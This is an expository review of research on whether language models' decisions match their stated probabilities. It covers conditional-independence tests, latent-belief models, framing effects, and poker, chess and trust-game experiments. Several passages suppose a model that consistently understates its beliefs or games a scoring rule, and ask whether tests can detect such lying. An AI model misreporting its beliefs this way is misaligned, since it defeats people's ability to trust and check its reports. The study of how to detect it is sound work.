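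Many of the estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval for GPT-5 with high reasoning on heart disease runs from 0.8% to 7.6%, so the gap could be trivial or fairly serious. For four of the 16 combinations, the first version found no reliable improvement from adding the true condition.

The models did better on monotonicity. In the revised paper, it held strictly in 9 of the 16 combinations, was clearly violated in one, and fell in between in the other six. In the first version, which compared two actions at a time, the choice between diagnosing and clearing violated monotonicity only for Llama on diabetes. Most of the other violations involved deferral. GPT-5 with high reasoning had no violations.

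### How firm the failures are

The conclusion that all 16 combinations failed needs some caution. It comes from an estimate of conditional mutual information, which measures how closely the action and the outcome are related once the stated probability is known. This measure is zero if they are then unrelated, and about 0.06 in the 100-patient example, using natural logarithms. The estimates for the 16 combinations ranged from 0.02 to 0.42, with every 95% interval above zero.

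The highest estimate, 0.42, was for Llama on colic. With only three possible actions, a relationship that strong should have let a good predictor reduce its error by more than a quarter once it was given the true condition. The actual reduction was 0.6%, with an interval that included zero, so the two results can hardly both be right.

The five repetitions may partly explain this. The estimator compares each case with its three nearest neighbours, which will often be other answers about the same patient. Those answers share an outcome and will often share an action, so outcome and action can appear related when they are not. Some of the smaller failures may therefore not be real, but the larger ones, such as DeepSeek's on fever, appear in both measures.

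In the first version, Yamin and colleagues also tested whether preferences about particular kinds of patient could explain the failures. They gave the predictor all the patient's details as well as the stated probability. Knowing the true condition then usually helped the predictor less, but it still helped reliably in 12 of the 16 combinations. They took this as inconsistency that context could not explain.

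That interpretation is doubtful. The language model was given only those details, so it could not treat an ill patient differently from a healthy one with the same description. Any remaining improvement must come from chance or from the predictor not fully using the details. The original comparison, which left out the details, does not have this problem.

### Failure without a hidden belief

A real failure of sufficiency may occur because the model states its beliefs imprecisely, not because it is withholding one. Suppose a model correctly believes that half its patients have a 20% chance of illness and half have a 40% chance. Each probability it states is either 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with equal chance. The patients given 30% will then be an even mixture of both groups. If the model diagnoses patients whenever its belief is above one third, 40% of the patients it diagnoses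 in this mixture will be ill, compared with 20% of those it clears.

This model acts perfectly on its beliefs and does not intend to mislead, but it fails the test. Rounding would have the same effect. The noise in the example is realistic, since the models' answers to the same prompt had an average standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

Averaging repeated answers would reduce this problem. Smolin and Wilder later went further and estimated each belief from 16 different responses. For highly capable models, the remaining violation of sufficiency was below 5% on their scale. The table of 100 patients would score 27% on the same scale. The comparison is loose because they used different tasks and newer models, but it suggests much of the gap can come from relying on a single stated number.

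### What a pass leaves open

A model can pass both tests and still misreport every probability. Suppose it always states half of what it believes, so that it says 30% when it believes 60%. Whenever it states the same probability for two patients, it also holds the same belief about them, so its decision to diagnose adds no information beyond the stated probability. The share of patients it diagnoses rises with the stated probability, as monotonicity requires. If the model diagnoses whenever its belief is above 50%, an observer will see a threshold of 25% and conclude that it puts unusual weight on avoiding missed cases.

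The tests can therefore detect when a stated probability leaves out information, but not when the model distorts its probabilities consistently. Checking calibration might reveal the lie if the model's real beliefs were accurate, because about 60% of the patients it gave a 30% chance of illness would turn out to be ill. But an honest forecaster that underestimated the risk would produce the same figures. A dishonest model would be easier to catch if it distorted its answers differently for similar patients, because it could act differently towards patients to whom it had given the same probability.

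Meaningless answers can also pass the sufficiency test. Yamin and colleagues give the example of an agent that states a random probability and takes a random action. Its action contains no information about the outcome, so it can't contain any that the stated probability lacks. Testing for monotonicity does little to rule out such an agent, because it takes each action at the same rate in every bin, apart from chance variation, and a flat rate doesn't count as a fall. Researchers also need to check that the stated probabilities predict the actions at all.

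The sufficiency test is also limited in practice to cases with known outcomes. A researcher can apply it to old medical records or resolved forecasting questions, but not to a question about 2030. Testing monotonicity requires only the stated probabilities and the actions, so a researcher can do it immediately.

Models might also have preferences about the numbers they state, such as wanting a good score. The first version of the paper tested this by telling models how it would score their probabilities. Under squared error, the best policy is to report one's real belief. Under absolute error, it is to exaggerate. Someone who believes 30% and states r has an expected error of

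0.3(1 − r) + 0.7r = 0.3 + 0.4r,

which is smallest when r is 0.

GPT-5 with high reasoning did not take advantage of this. Its answers under absolute error typically differed from its usual ones by 0.06, which is less than the usual answers differed from one another (0.09). Llama's answers moved by 0.22, but they moved just as much under squared error, where it had no reason to change them, so it was probably reacting to the new wording and not trying to improve its score. Yamin and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than half the human participants also failed a related test of whether their beliefs stayed the same when the prizes changed.

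### Coherent probabilities and consistent decisions

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities agreed with one another. For each patient, they asked for the probability of illness, the probability of each possible value of some other fact, and the probability of illness given each value. Suppose a model gives a patient a 40% chance of having high blood pressure, and puts the chance of heart disease at 50% with high blood pressure and 20% without it. The overall chance of heart disease should be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 32%. If the model says 25%, its answer is 7 points too low, an error equal to 28% of the stated figure.

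The language models usually made much larger errors of this kind than a statistical model trained on the true probabilities. No language model was consistently better than the others, and those that did better on the tests of decisions did not reliably do better here. Yamin and colleagues conclude that obeying the rules of probability and acting consistently with stated probabilities may be separate properties, but four models are too few to show that the two are unrelated.

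Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reached a similar view from philosophy. They require a model's beliefs to be coherent, but argue that coherence alone is not enough to identify a belief. They also require the model to use the belief, and Yamin and colleagues present their tests as a way to apply that requirement. The sufficiency and monotonicity tests compare the model's stated probabilities with its decision, but they cannot show that the stated probabilities caused the decision.

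## Inferring one belief from many answers

A stated probability is one of many responses that can show how likely a model considers an event. A model that gives a patient a 30% chance of kidney disease might also call the disease "somewhat unlikely", recommend a screening test and turn down a bet at 2:1 that the patient is ill. In a September 2026 paper, Smolin and Wilder treat every such response as a noisy sign of one hidden number, the model's latent belief. They estimate this number from some of the responses and check how well it predicts the rest.

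The approach draws on interpretationism, the philosophical position that a system has beliefs if and only if one can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and acts rationally. On this view, whether a model has a belief depends on how much of its behaviour one can predict from a single number, so two contradictory answers don't settle the question. People also contradict themselves, because it is hard to turn a vague belief into an exact number or a choice. Wilder notes on his blog that people's actions can usually be predicted well from their beliefs and desires, and argues that it would be very useful to be able to predict language models in the same way.

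### From responses to a belief

Let z be the latent belief in a particular case, such as one patient, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each yes-or-no decision j, Smolin and Wilder assume that

logit Pr(yes to decision j | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the logarithm of the odds. The number αⱼ sets how readily the model says yes to that prompt, and βⱼ sets how sharply its choices respond to the belief. Keeping βⱼ positive builds in monotonicity. The model says yes half the time when logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ, and the z that satisfies this is the fitted decision threshold. Both of the settings below have a threshold of one third, but the larger β makes the choices much less random.

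| Latent belief | Chance of yes, α = 1.39 and β = 2 | Chance of yes, α = 4.16 and β = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 2% |
| 33.3% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% | 98% |

Written probabilities have their own formula, in which the number a model writes varies around an average of z, the latent belief. This sets the latent belief's scale, so a value of 0.30 means the model would write about 30% on average. The latent belief is therefore closer to a stated probability with the noise removed than to a hidden opinion behind it.

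Suppose a model's belief is 20% in half the cases and 50% in the other half, and its decisions follow the middle column of the table. If it says yes once, the 50% belief becomes four times as likely as the 20% belief. If it says yes to three such questions, the 50% belief is 64 times as likely, and the chance of a yes to a fourth question is about 79%. The real calculation works the same way, but it allows any belief between 0% and 100% and estimates from the data how common each belief is.

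Smolin and Wilder fitted the equations separately for each language model and each kind of task. They used about 80% of the cases for fitting and kept the rest for testing. To predict a response in a test case, they estimated the belief only from other responses to that case.

### The cases and the prompts

There were three tasks, each with 500 cases. In the kidney task, the model read a patient's profile from a US national health survey, with details such as age, blood pressure history and smoking. The second task used Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to identify the hidden werewolves and vote them out. The model read the transcript of a game between language models, limited to what one player could see, and judged whether a different player was a werewolf. In the third task, the model forecast the results of social-science experiments by reading two versions of a survey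 and judging which would produce the higher average answer.

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models: Gemma 3 in its 4B, 12B and 27B sizes, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model answered 16 prompts about each case, and every prompt told it to reason first. Three prompts asked how likely the event was, one as a number, one on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice between five ranges. The other 13 asked for decisions. One was a plain question, such as whether to recommend screening, and the other 12 specified when saying yes would be worthwhile.

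The researchers kept only cases in which they could read all 16 answers. That was nearly every case for most models, but only 63% of Llama's Werewolf cases. If Llama failed to follow the answer format mainly in confusing cases, the remaining cases make it look more coherent than it is.

### Three wordings of one choice

The 12 decisions consisted of the same four problems in three wordings. In the kidney task, one of these problems was worded as follows:

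- **Threshold:** screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%.
- **Error costs:** failing to screen a patient with the disease costs twice as much as screening one without it.
- **Bet:** accepting gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

Suppose the patient's chance of having the disease is 40%. Under the error costs, not screening has an expected cost of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and screening has an expected cost of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so screening is better by 0.2. The bet has an expected gain of 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, the same amount. For any probability p, the advantage of saying yes is 3p − 1 in both wordings, which is positive when p is above one third. The other three problems used ratios of 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

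The wordings are equivalent only for an agent that weighs gains and losses equally. Turning down the bet guarantees 0 points, while either choice in the error-cost version can lead to a loss. An agent that feels losses twice as strongly as gains will accept the bet only if 2p is greater than 2(1 − p), so p must be above one half. Its threshold in the error-cost version is still one third, because doubling both losses leaves their ratio unchanged. This agent could hold a consistent belief of 40% and still choose differently in the two versions. Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether such framing effects are irrational.

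### How well one number predicts the rest

In the main test, the researchers estimated a model's belief from its three answers about likelihood and used that estimate to predict its 13 decisions. They then estimated the belief from the decisions and predicted the answers. They scored the predictions with the concordance index, which measures ranking accuracy. For each decision, the index pairs every case where the model said yes with every case where it said no, and measures how often the prediction was higher for the yes case. Guessing would score 0.5.

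The more capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95 across the three tasks, and the predictions explained 60–90% of the variation in their responses. The less capable models scored much lower. Their choices tended to move in the right direction as the latent belief rose, but the relationship was weak and noisy. The strongest models came closer to switching from no to yes at a fixed threshold.

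Some of that accuracy comes from easy comparisons. Almost any measure of health, even one unrelated to belief, would correctly rank a 75-year-old with diabetes against a healthy 25-year-old. Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one and, separately, allowing a more flexible relationship between belief and action. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions, which makes the result more persuasive. If screening decisions and bets depended on very different hidden quantities, a second number should have helped, although small improvements would be hard to detect with about 100 test cases per task.

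They also tested whether the equations carried over to new kinds of prompt. For this they used a single α and β for all the wordings:

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where τ is the threshold that the prompt implies. They fitted this on two wordings and predicted the third, or fitted it on two tasks and predicted decisions in the third. For the best models, ranking accuracy stayed close to 1, and the predictions explained roughly 60–80% of the variation. A statistical model that had simply learned which patients a language model tends to screen could not predict its votes in Werewolf. For weaker models, accuracy fell considerably, so an observer would need to see examples of each kind of decision before predicting it.

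A single written probability was often nearly as informative as the full set of answers. In the best models, it gave over 90% of the predictive performance, measured by how far the concordance index rose above the chance level of 0.5. For example, if all the other answers gave a score of 0.90, a written probability with 90% of that improvement would score 0.86. In weaker models, it was a much poorer substitute. With a stronger model, asking once for a probability may be enough to tell which cases the model is more likely to act on.

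### Predictable but inconsistent

A model can be easy to predict without acting in line with its stated probabilities. Suppose it accepts the 2:1 bet only when it gives the event more than a 50% chance. The correct threshold is 33.3%, so it wrongly declines the bet at 40%. But its belief is higher in every case where it accepts than in any case where it declines, so its ranking accuracy is perfect. The equation fits a threshold of 50%. If the model's beliefs were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would make the wrong choice in one case out of six.

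A model that ignored the odds would do just as well. If it accepted every bet on an event it considered more likely than not, the main version of the equations would fit a threshold of 50% to each of the four bets and predict the choices perfectly. At odds of 19:1, where the correct threshold is 5%, the model would be wrong 45% of the time.

The version with a shared α and β is stricter, because it requires the thresholds to move with the terms in the prompt. It can still absorb a steady mismatch. Suppose a model always requires twice the correct odds before saying yes:

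| Correct threshold | Threshold the model uses |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 18.2% |
| 20% | 33.3% |
| 33.3% | 50% |

The shared α could account for all four errors at once, provided the model made them in every wording.

To check for consistency directly, Smolin and Wilder compared the fitted thresholds with the ones the prompts implied, and showed the results for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the correct thresholds. The weaker models were further away and often had different thresholds for equivalent wordings. They often needed a higher belief to say yes when the choice was worded as a bet. This could be due to loss aversion or, in the kidney task, to reluctance to recommend a bet on someone's illness.

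Smolin and Wilder conclude that weaker models may have degrees of belief that aren't held as probabilities. Such a model might consistently rank one patient as more likely to be ill than another, but give probabilities, bets and screening decisions that don't match each other. Its stated probabilities would then be useful for telling which patient it considers more likely to be ill, but would not reliably predict what it will do at a given threshold.

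This comparison can detect consistent underreporting, which sufficiency and monotonicity cannot. A model that always states half the probability it believes can satisfy both conditions. But if it follows an instruction to act above 33.3%, its decisions will switch when it states about 17%, so the fitted threshold will be too low. A low threshold doesn't prove dishonesty, because a model that ignored the instruction and acted too readily could produce the same figure.

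The good results for GPT-5.6 Terra do not show that models generally follow stated payoffs. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, models told about penalties for wrong answers usually kept answering. The latent-belief equations could rank such a model's choices well, but the fitted threshold would stay low as the correct threshold rose. The paper suggests that current training methods or leaderboards do not teach models to account for risk. Declining to answer may also be a special case, because a habit of always answering would not affect a decision about a kidney patient in the same way.

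### Gains, losses and other changes of wording

Other studies have found large framing effects, some in fairly recent models. The best-known test, devised by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes the same outcomes as either lives saved or lives lost. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) asked models to choose between saving 200 of 600 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Another version replaced "200 people are saved" with "400 people will die". The researchers also used scenarios about money, equipment and a wildfire.

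When the models were given only the scenario, all six chose the safe option less often if the prompt described losses than if it described gains. The difference was 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 79 for Llama 4 Maverick, which chose the safe option 84% of the time for gains and 5% for losses. The other models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3 235B.

A change of belief cannot explain all of this, because half of the scenarios state the exact probability of success. In those, the wording must have affected how the models valued the outcomes, or triggered a habit that had little to do with beliefs or values. Framing effects therefore do not always show that a model lacks a stable belief.

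The models in that experiment answered with a single letter, and the researchers turned off Gemini's reasoning. When GPT-4.1 read short cards about the two options before answering, the difference fell to 4 points. GPT-4o mini's difference was 60 points with no cards and 66 with four. Most of the cards also gave reasons to prefer the safe option, so the reductions may not mean that the models relied less on the wording.

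Reasoning seems to matter more. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models on choices between gambles and found that they fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually chose the higher expected payoff and were insensitive to whether outcomes were described as gains or losses. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were highly sensitive to that wording. Comparisons of related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main cause of the difference. The gambles were based on only three pairs, but the result is consistent with the weak framing effects in GPT-5.6 Terra.

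Reasoning models may be less reliable when the prompt does not specify the payoffs. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for advice on medical, financial and other serious decisions. The prompts described the same prospect in different ways, for example as an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of not succeeding. The recommendation changed between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32.4% of cases overall and 33.4% for GPT-5. Direct switches between "yes" and "no" occurred in only 0.63% of cases. Most of the changes were from "uncertain" to "no" when the prompt mentioned failure. Without stated payoffs, the models had to decide what chance of success was good enough, so a small shift in that standard could change the advice in borderline cases.

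Wording can also affect beliefs about other players. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a group vote in which individual and group interests conflicted. The models chose one option 4.3% of the time when the wording emphasised individual risk and 68.8% of the time when it emphasised cooperation. A player's best choice here can depend on what the others do, and a cooperative description could reasonably lead a model to expect more cooperation from others reading the same text. The difference therefore does not by itself show that the models were irrational.

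### Different runs of the same model

A model may also form different beliefs about the same case at different times, because it generates its reasoning partly at random. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about how likely an event was, without asking for a number. They collected five separate pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases per task. They then had the model continue from each piece five times, giving a probability each time, which produced 750 answers per model and task.

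Answers that followed the same reasoning were more alike than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case. Within a case, differences between the pieces of reasoning typically accounted for about half the variation in the stated probabilities (an intraclass correlation of around 0.5).

A second experiment used 20 pieces of reasoning per case and followed each with all 16 prompts. Belief estimates usually predicted a model's responses better, sometimes much better, when they came from the same piece of reasoning as the responses. Estimates from different reasoning still had some predictive value. Training therefore seems to give a model similar beliefs across runs, which then change in different ways depending on the reasoning in each run.

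The shared text may be a simpler explanation for part of the similarity. If the reasoning ends by calling kidney disease "quite unlikely", the model may just turn that phrase into a number or a choice in later answers. The similarity would still help predict what the model does next, but it would be weaker evidence that the model had formed a belief that affects its answers in ways the written reasoning alone does not.

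Differences between runs can create an apparent belief-action gap. Suppose a model's belief about an event averages 40% but varies between runs with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. It would fall below one third, the break-even point for a 2:1 bet, in about 17% of runs. If a researcher measured the belief in one run and offered the bet in another, the measured belief and the betting decision would conflict about 28% of the time, even if the model acted perfectly on its belief in every run.

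If a researcher asks a model for a probability in one conversation and offers it a bet in another, the model may reason differently in each. Doing both in one conversation would avoid this problem, but the stated probability could then influence the bet. With the branching method, the researcher saves one piece of reasoning and continues it twice, asking for a probability in one continuation and offering the bet in the other. Both answers then start from the same reasoning, and neither can affect the other.

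Longer conversations may produce larger differences. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, 2025) reports that models' stated beliefs shift after extended talking or reading, and that their behaviour changes in line with these shifts. A probability obtained at the start of a long task may therefore not reflect what the model believes by the end.

### Why the betting experiment looked worse

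The best match rate in the betting experiment by Pal and colleagues was 79%, which is not comparable with a ranking accuracy of 0.9. Several differences between the experiments could explain why Smolin and Wilder reached a more favourable conclusion.

Model generation probably explains some of the difference. The newest model Pal and colleagues tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the later study, which used the same prompts and scoring for all nine models, more capable models were generally more coherent. But the nine did not include GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so this comparison does not show how much better newer models would do on the Metaculus questions.

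The visible price is another likely cause, since it could have changed the models' estimates before they bet. In the kidney task, the 2:1 odds were the same for every patient, so they gave no information about who was ill. The Metaculus price, however, was a serious forecast of the event. It would therefore often have been close to the model's own probability, and a small change in that probability could then reverse which bet was right.

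The most fundamental difference is in the scoring. Pal and colleagues used the price as the threshold, whereas the data determine the threshold for the ranking score. A model that always bet on the likelier outcome would make many mistakes by the betting study's standard but could still get a perfect ranking score.

GPT-5.6 Terra's fitted thresholds were close to the correct ones, which suggests that scoring isn't the whole explanation. A direct count of how often each model accepted a bet that its own written probability made worthwhile would be easier to compare with the 79%. This could be counted from Smolin and Wilder's data, since the 16 responses already include a written probability and four bets for every case.

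The medical study by Yamin and colleagues also found only small discrepancies in the strongest models, but it is not fully independent support because Bryan Wilder co-wrote both papers and the latent-belief equations build on the same theory of what a belief should do. Another group could run a stronger test by giving GPT-5.6 Terra the Metaculus questions, hiding the price in half the trials until after the model had reasoned, and scoring its bets by the original rule.

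## Games with hidden information, and how people compare

In some simple card games, the researcher knows which card the opponent holds and can calculate what a player should believe about it after every move. The researcher can also ask the player what it believes and check whether its next move is the best one given that answer. By contrast, nobody can calculate the correct probability that a bill will pass or that a real patient has kidney disease. Werewolf, which Smolin and Wilder used, has hidden roles, but its clues come from open conversation, so no formula gives the correct belief there either.

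### One hand of poker

Kuhn poker uses three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put in one chip and receive one card. A player can check, which means adding nothing, or bet one more chip. The other player can then call the bet by matching it, or fold and lose the chip already put in. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

Suppose a player holds the queen and checks, and the opponent bets. The opponent must have the king or the jack, and both were equally likely at the start. At equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing strategy alone, an opponent in this position always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack one time in three. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the king is now

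0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.75.

Folding loses one chip. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king. If p is the probability of the jack, the expected result of calling is 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2, so calling is better than folding when p is above 0.25.

The correct probability that the opponent holds the king is 75%, which makes calling and folding equally good. A player who puts it at 60% is off by 15 percentage points. That belief leaves a 40% chance of the jack, so calling loses 0.4 chips on average, which is better than folding. If the player folds, the move contradicts the stated belief, even though folding would be fine under the correct one.

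That tie is typical of games with bluffing, because when one player bluffs at the equilibrium rate, the other player's two choices have the same expected payoff. A small error in the belief can therefore change which move seems best, just as a small change in a forecast close to the Metaculus price could reverse the right bet.

### Three small models in five games

In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) scored almost 1.2 million decisions by three small open models: Qwen2.5 14B, Mistral Nemo 12B and OLMo 2 13B. The models played Kuhn poker, Leduc (a larger poker game), Liar's Dice, the bidding game Goofspiel and the board game Dark Hex. Their four opponents included one that played an equilibrium strategy and one that always bet.

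At each decision, the researchers asked for a move and then, in a separate call, for probabilities over the opponent's hidden card, die or other secret. They measured the distance between these stated probabilities and the correct ones as

½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|,

which is the amount of probability that would have to move to make them equal. In the poker hand above it is ½(0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15. The researchers excluded most of the belief scores from Goofspiel and Dark Hex, usually because the model had seen too few different situations. These are the average distances for the rest:

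| Belief | Qwen | OLMo | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's stated belief | 0.250 | 0.283 | 0.288 |
| Equal probability for every possibility | 0.353 | 0.349 | 0.342 |
| The starting probabilities, never updated | 0.175 | 0.180 | 0.167 |

The models would have done better by stating the starting probabilities every time. This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the starting probabilities are exactly right at a player's first decision in each hand. On later decisions, the models' average distance was about 0.42, compared with 0.42 to 0.49 for the starting probabilities, so the models gained little or nothing from watching their opponents.

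The "correct" belief in these figures assumes an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy. Against the opponent that always bets, a bet gives no information about the card, so the king and the jack remain equally likely. Rating them equally likely would then be sensible, but the study would score that answer as 0.25 away from the correct one. However, Kingston and colleagues phrased the belief question on the assumption that nobody could exploit the opponent, which makes the equilibrium belief a reasonable target.

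### Whether the moves followed the beliefs

The second measure is the share of moves that were the best response to the model's own stated belief. A random move passes this test half the time in Kuhn poker, where a player has two options, but only about 12% of the time in Liar's Dice, where there are up to 12. The useful figure is therefore how far a model's share exceeds chance.

Some models also made the same move every time in a given kind of situation, whatever cards they held, as OLMo did in Kuhn poker and Mistral did in Leduc. Such a move may match a belief only by coincidence. When Kingston and colleagues kept only the match-ups where most decisions came from situations in which the model varied its move, the margin over chance was 0.19 for Qwen, 0.17 for Mistral and −0.04 for OLMo.

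These three numbers are not a ranking of the models, because they come from different games. Mistral's is from Kuhn poker alone and OLMo's is from Liar's Dice alone, while Qwen's covers both of those and Leduc. A comparison within each game, including the fixed moves, gives these margins in percentage points:

| Game | Qwen | Mistral | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | +13 | +17 | +2 |
| Leduc | +15 | +6 | +12 |
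| Liar's Dice | +30 | +7 | −4 |

Mistral's moves matched its stated beliefs slightly more often than Qwen's did in Kuhn poker, and much less often in Liar's Dice. Qwen was most consistent relative to chance in Liar's Dice, but even there, only 44% of its moves were the best response to its stated belief.

Near-ties do not explain the low match rates. When Kingston and colleagues counted any move within 0.01 of the best value as correct, the chance rate rose along with the models' scores, and Qwen's overall margin over chance fell from 0.18 to 0.15.

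Some evidence suggests that the models' moves were connected to their stated beliefs. In Kuhn poker, Qwen's moves fit its own stated beliefs 13 points better than chance, but fit the correct beliefs only 2 points better. Mistral's moves fit its stated beliefs 17 points better than chance and the correct beliefs 2 points worse. If the models had simply played good poker and ignored their stated beliefs, the correct beliefs should have predicted their moves at least as well. In Leduc poker, however, the correct beliefs predicted both models' moves better than the stated ones did.

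The main weakness is that the belief prompt specifies an opponent nobody can exploit, while the prompt for the move does not. In the earlier hand, a model might give the king an 80% chance against a perfect opponent but only 60% against an ordinary one who bluffs too much. The model would be right to call in the actual game, but Kingston and colleagues would count the call as inconsistent with the stated 80%. They plan to repeat the test with matching prompts, and they make no claim about what the models believe internally.

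The models played fixed moves partly because they were run at temperature 0. At temperature 0.2, OLMo began to vary its moves in Kuhn poker, but the overall results for beliefs and consistency hardly changed.

### Chess with a secret royal piece

In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) used a chess variant he designed, in which players can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. They can do this from their fourth turn, and again after 15 more moves. Capturing the opponent's royal piece wins the game. On every turn, the model chose a move and, in the same response, gave probabilities for which opposing piece was royal.

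Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal, and only one was. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 such captures, Gemini 3 Flash in 7 of 24 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8. When allowed longer responses, Gemini 3 Flash was right in 4 of 10. These samples are small, and only the difference between Flash-Lite and Pro is statistically clear.

Flash-Lite's stated beliefs were badly wrong, but its captures fitted them. If a player thinks a piece is probably royal, capturing it is an excellent move, because the capture would probably win the game. These results therefore concern accuracy and are close to the opposite of a belief-action gap.

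It may not have been possible to locate the royal piece. Once transfers were possible, no predictor that Joshi tried, including a program with access to the game's hidden data, reliably beat giving every piece an equal chance, or about 8% each with 12 opposing pieces left. The model's mistake was therefore being so confident, rather than missing clues that would have identified the piece.

Joshi separately checked whether Flash-Lite's captures followed its stated beliefs. In 91 cases, the model named at least two possible squares for the royal piece and captured something on the same turn. The captured piece was on one of the named squares 26% of the time, compared with 29% expected by chance. The model's guesses therefore seem to have had little influence on what it captured.

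That does not make the captures inconsistent, because taking an undefended queen is usually a good move even if the queen isn't royal. In one game, the model assigned probabilities of 70% and 20% to two squares and none to a third. It then captured a piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons and won, because that piece was royal. Full chess is too complex to calculate the best response to a belief, as one can in Kuhn poker. A better test would look only at turns when the model could have captured the piece it considered most likely to be royal, since passing up a 70% chance of winning at once would be hard to justify.

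### Models predicting their own role-play

Researchers also use language models to play invented people in social-science simulations. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict how their own characters would behave. It used the trust game, in which a player with $10 decides how much to send to a second player. The second player receives triple that amount and decides how much to return.

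Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B each played 50 characters with traits such as age, education and openness. The models also predicted, for each trait, how much money different groups would send. Mannekote and colleagues compared the predicted ranking of the groups with their ranking in the simulation. The median rank correlation across traits was 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.00 for Llama 3.1 8B.

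These correlations are rough. Citizenship, for example, divides the characters into only two groups, so its correlation can only be +1 or −1. The models' overestimates of how much traits matter are clearer. All three predicted that openness would account for about 55 percentage points more of the variation in the amounts sent than it did. When the models forecast their own choices over six rounds, their errors were mostly larger for later rounds.

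"Belief" here means a model's forecast of its own behaviour, so a wrong forecast is not a belief-action gap in the usual sense. The sender's decision should depend on how much it expects the other player to return. Sending money makes a profit on average if the other player returns more than a third of the tripled amount, but the study did not compare the amounts sent with the returns the sender expected. Its results are still a reason for caution about relying on a model's account of how it would act.

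### How often people act on their stated beliefs

Economists have run similar tests on people. Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, had 28 students play a simple game for money. Two players chose Green or Red at the same time and received these points, with the first player's listed first:

| First player's choice | Second player chooses Green | Second player chooses Red |
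|---|---|---|
| Green | 6, 2 | 3, 5 |
| Red | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

If the first player believes the opponent will choose Green with probability q, choosing Green earns 3 + 3q points on average and choosing Red earns 5 − 2q, so Green is better when q is above 0.4. The students played 60 rounds against the same opponent. Before each choice, they wrote down their probabilities for the opponent's move, and they could earn up to 10 cents for an accurate forecast.

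The students' choices were the best response to their stated beliefs 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Nyarko and Schotter also calculated what the students would have believed if they had averaged their opponents' past moves. By the scoring rule used for payment, those averages predicted the opponents' moves slightly better than the students' own forecasts did, but the students' choices were the best response to them only about 55% of the time. People can therefore also act quite consistently on inaccurate beliefs.

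Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, found much less consistency. Their participants played 14 different games once each, with three options per player. On average, participants failed to choose the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half the games. Pedro Rey-Biel made the same comparison in *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Normal Form Games* (2009).

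The number of options explains part of the difference between the two rates. If a player follows their stated belief in a share s of decisions and otherwise chooses at random, their match rate with two options is s + (1 − s)/2, so a rate of 76% implies that s is 52%. With three options, the same player would match 52% + 48%/3 = 68% of the time, still well above the just over half that Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found. Nyarko and Schotter's students also had 60 rounds to learn one game, while the other participants faced a new game each time.

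Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker argue that people think about a game differently when choosing a move than when stating a belief. According to the working-paper version of their study, participants seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs. For example, someone might choose the option with the highest average payoff, as though the opponent picked at random. When asked what the opponent will do, they might notice that one of the opponent's options is clearly the best. A statistical test that allowed for random errors still rejected the hypothesis that participants' moves were consistent with their stated beliefs.

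Something similar could have happened to the models in the poker study. The belief prompt took them through the update in three steps and described a strong opponent, so it may have led them to think more strategically than the move prompt did.

### Asking before or after the move

Asking people for their beliefs first could change how they play, perhaps by making them think harder about the opponent. The experiments suggest this effect is usually small. Nyarko and Schotter had a second group play without being asked for beliefs, and concluded that asking had not made the students focus on their beliefs. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker varied the order of the tasks and found mostly insignificant effects on later moves.

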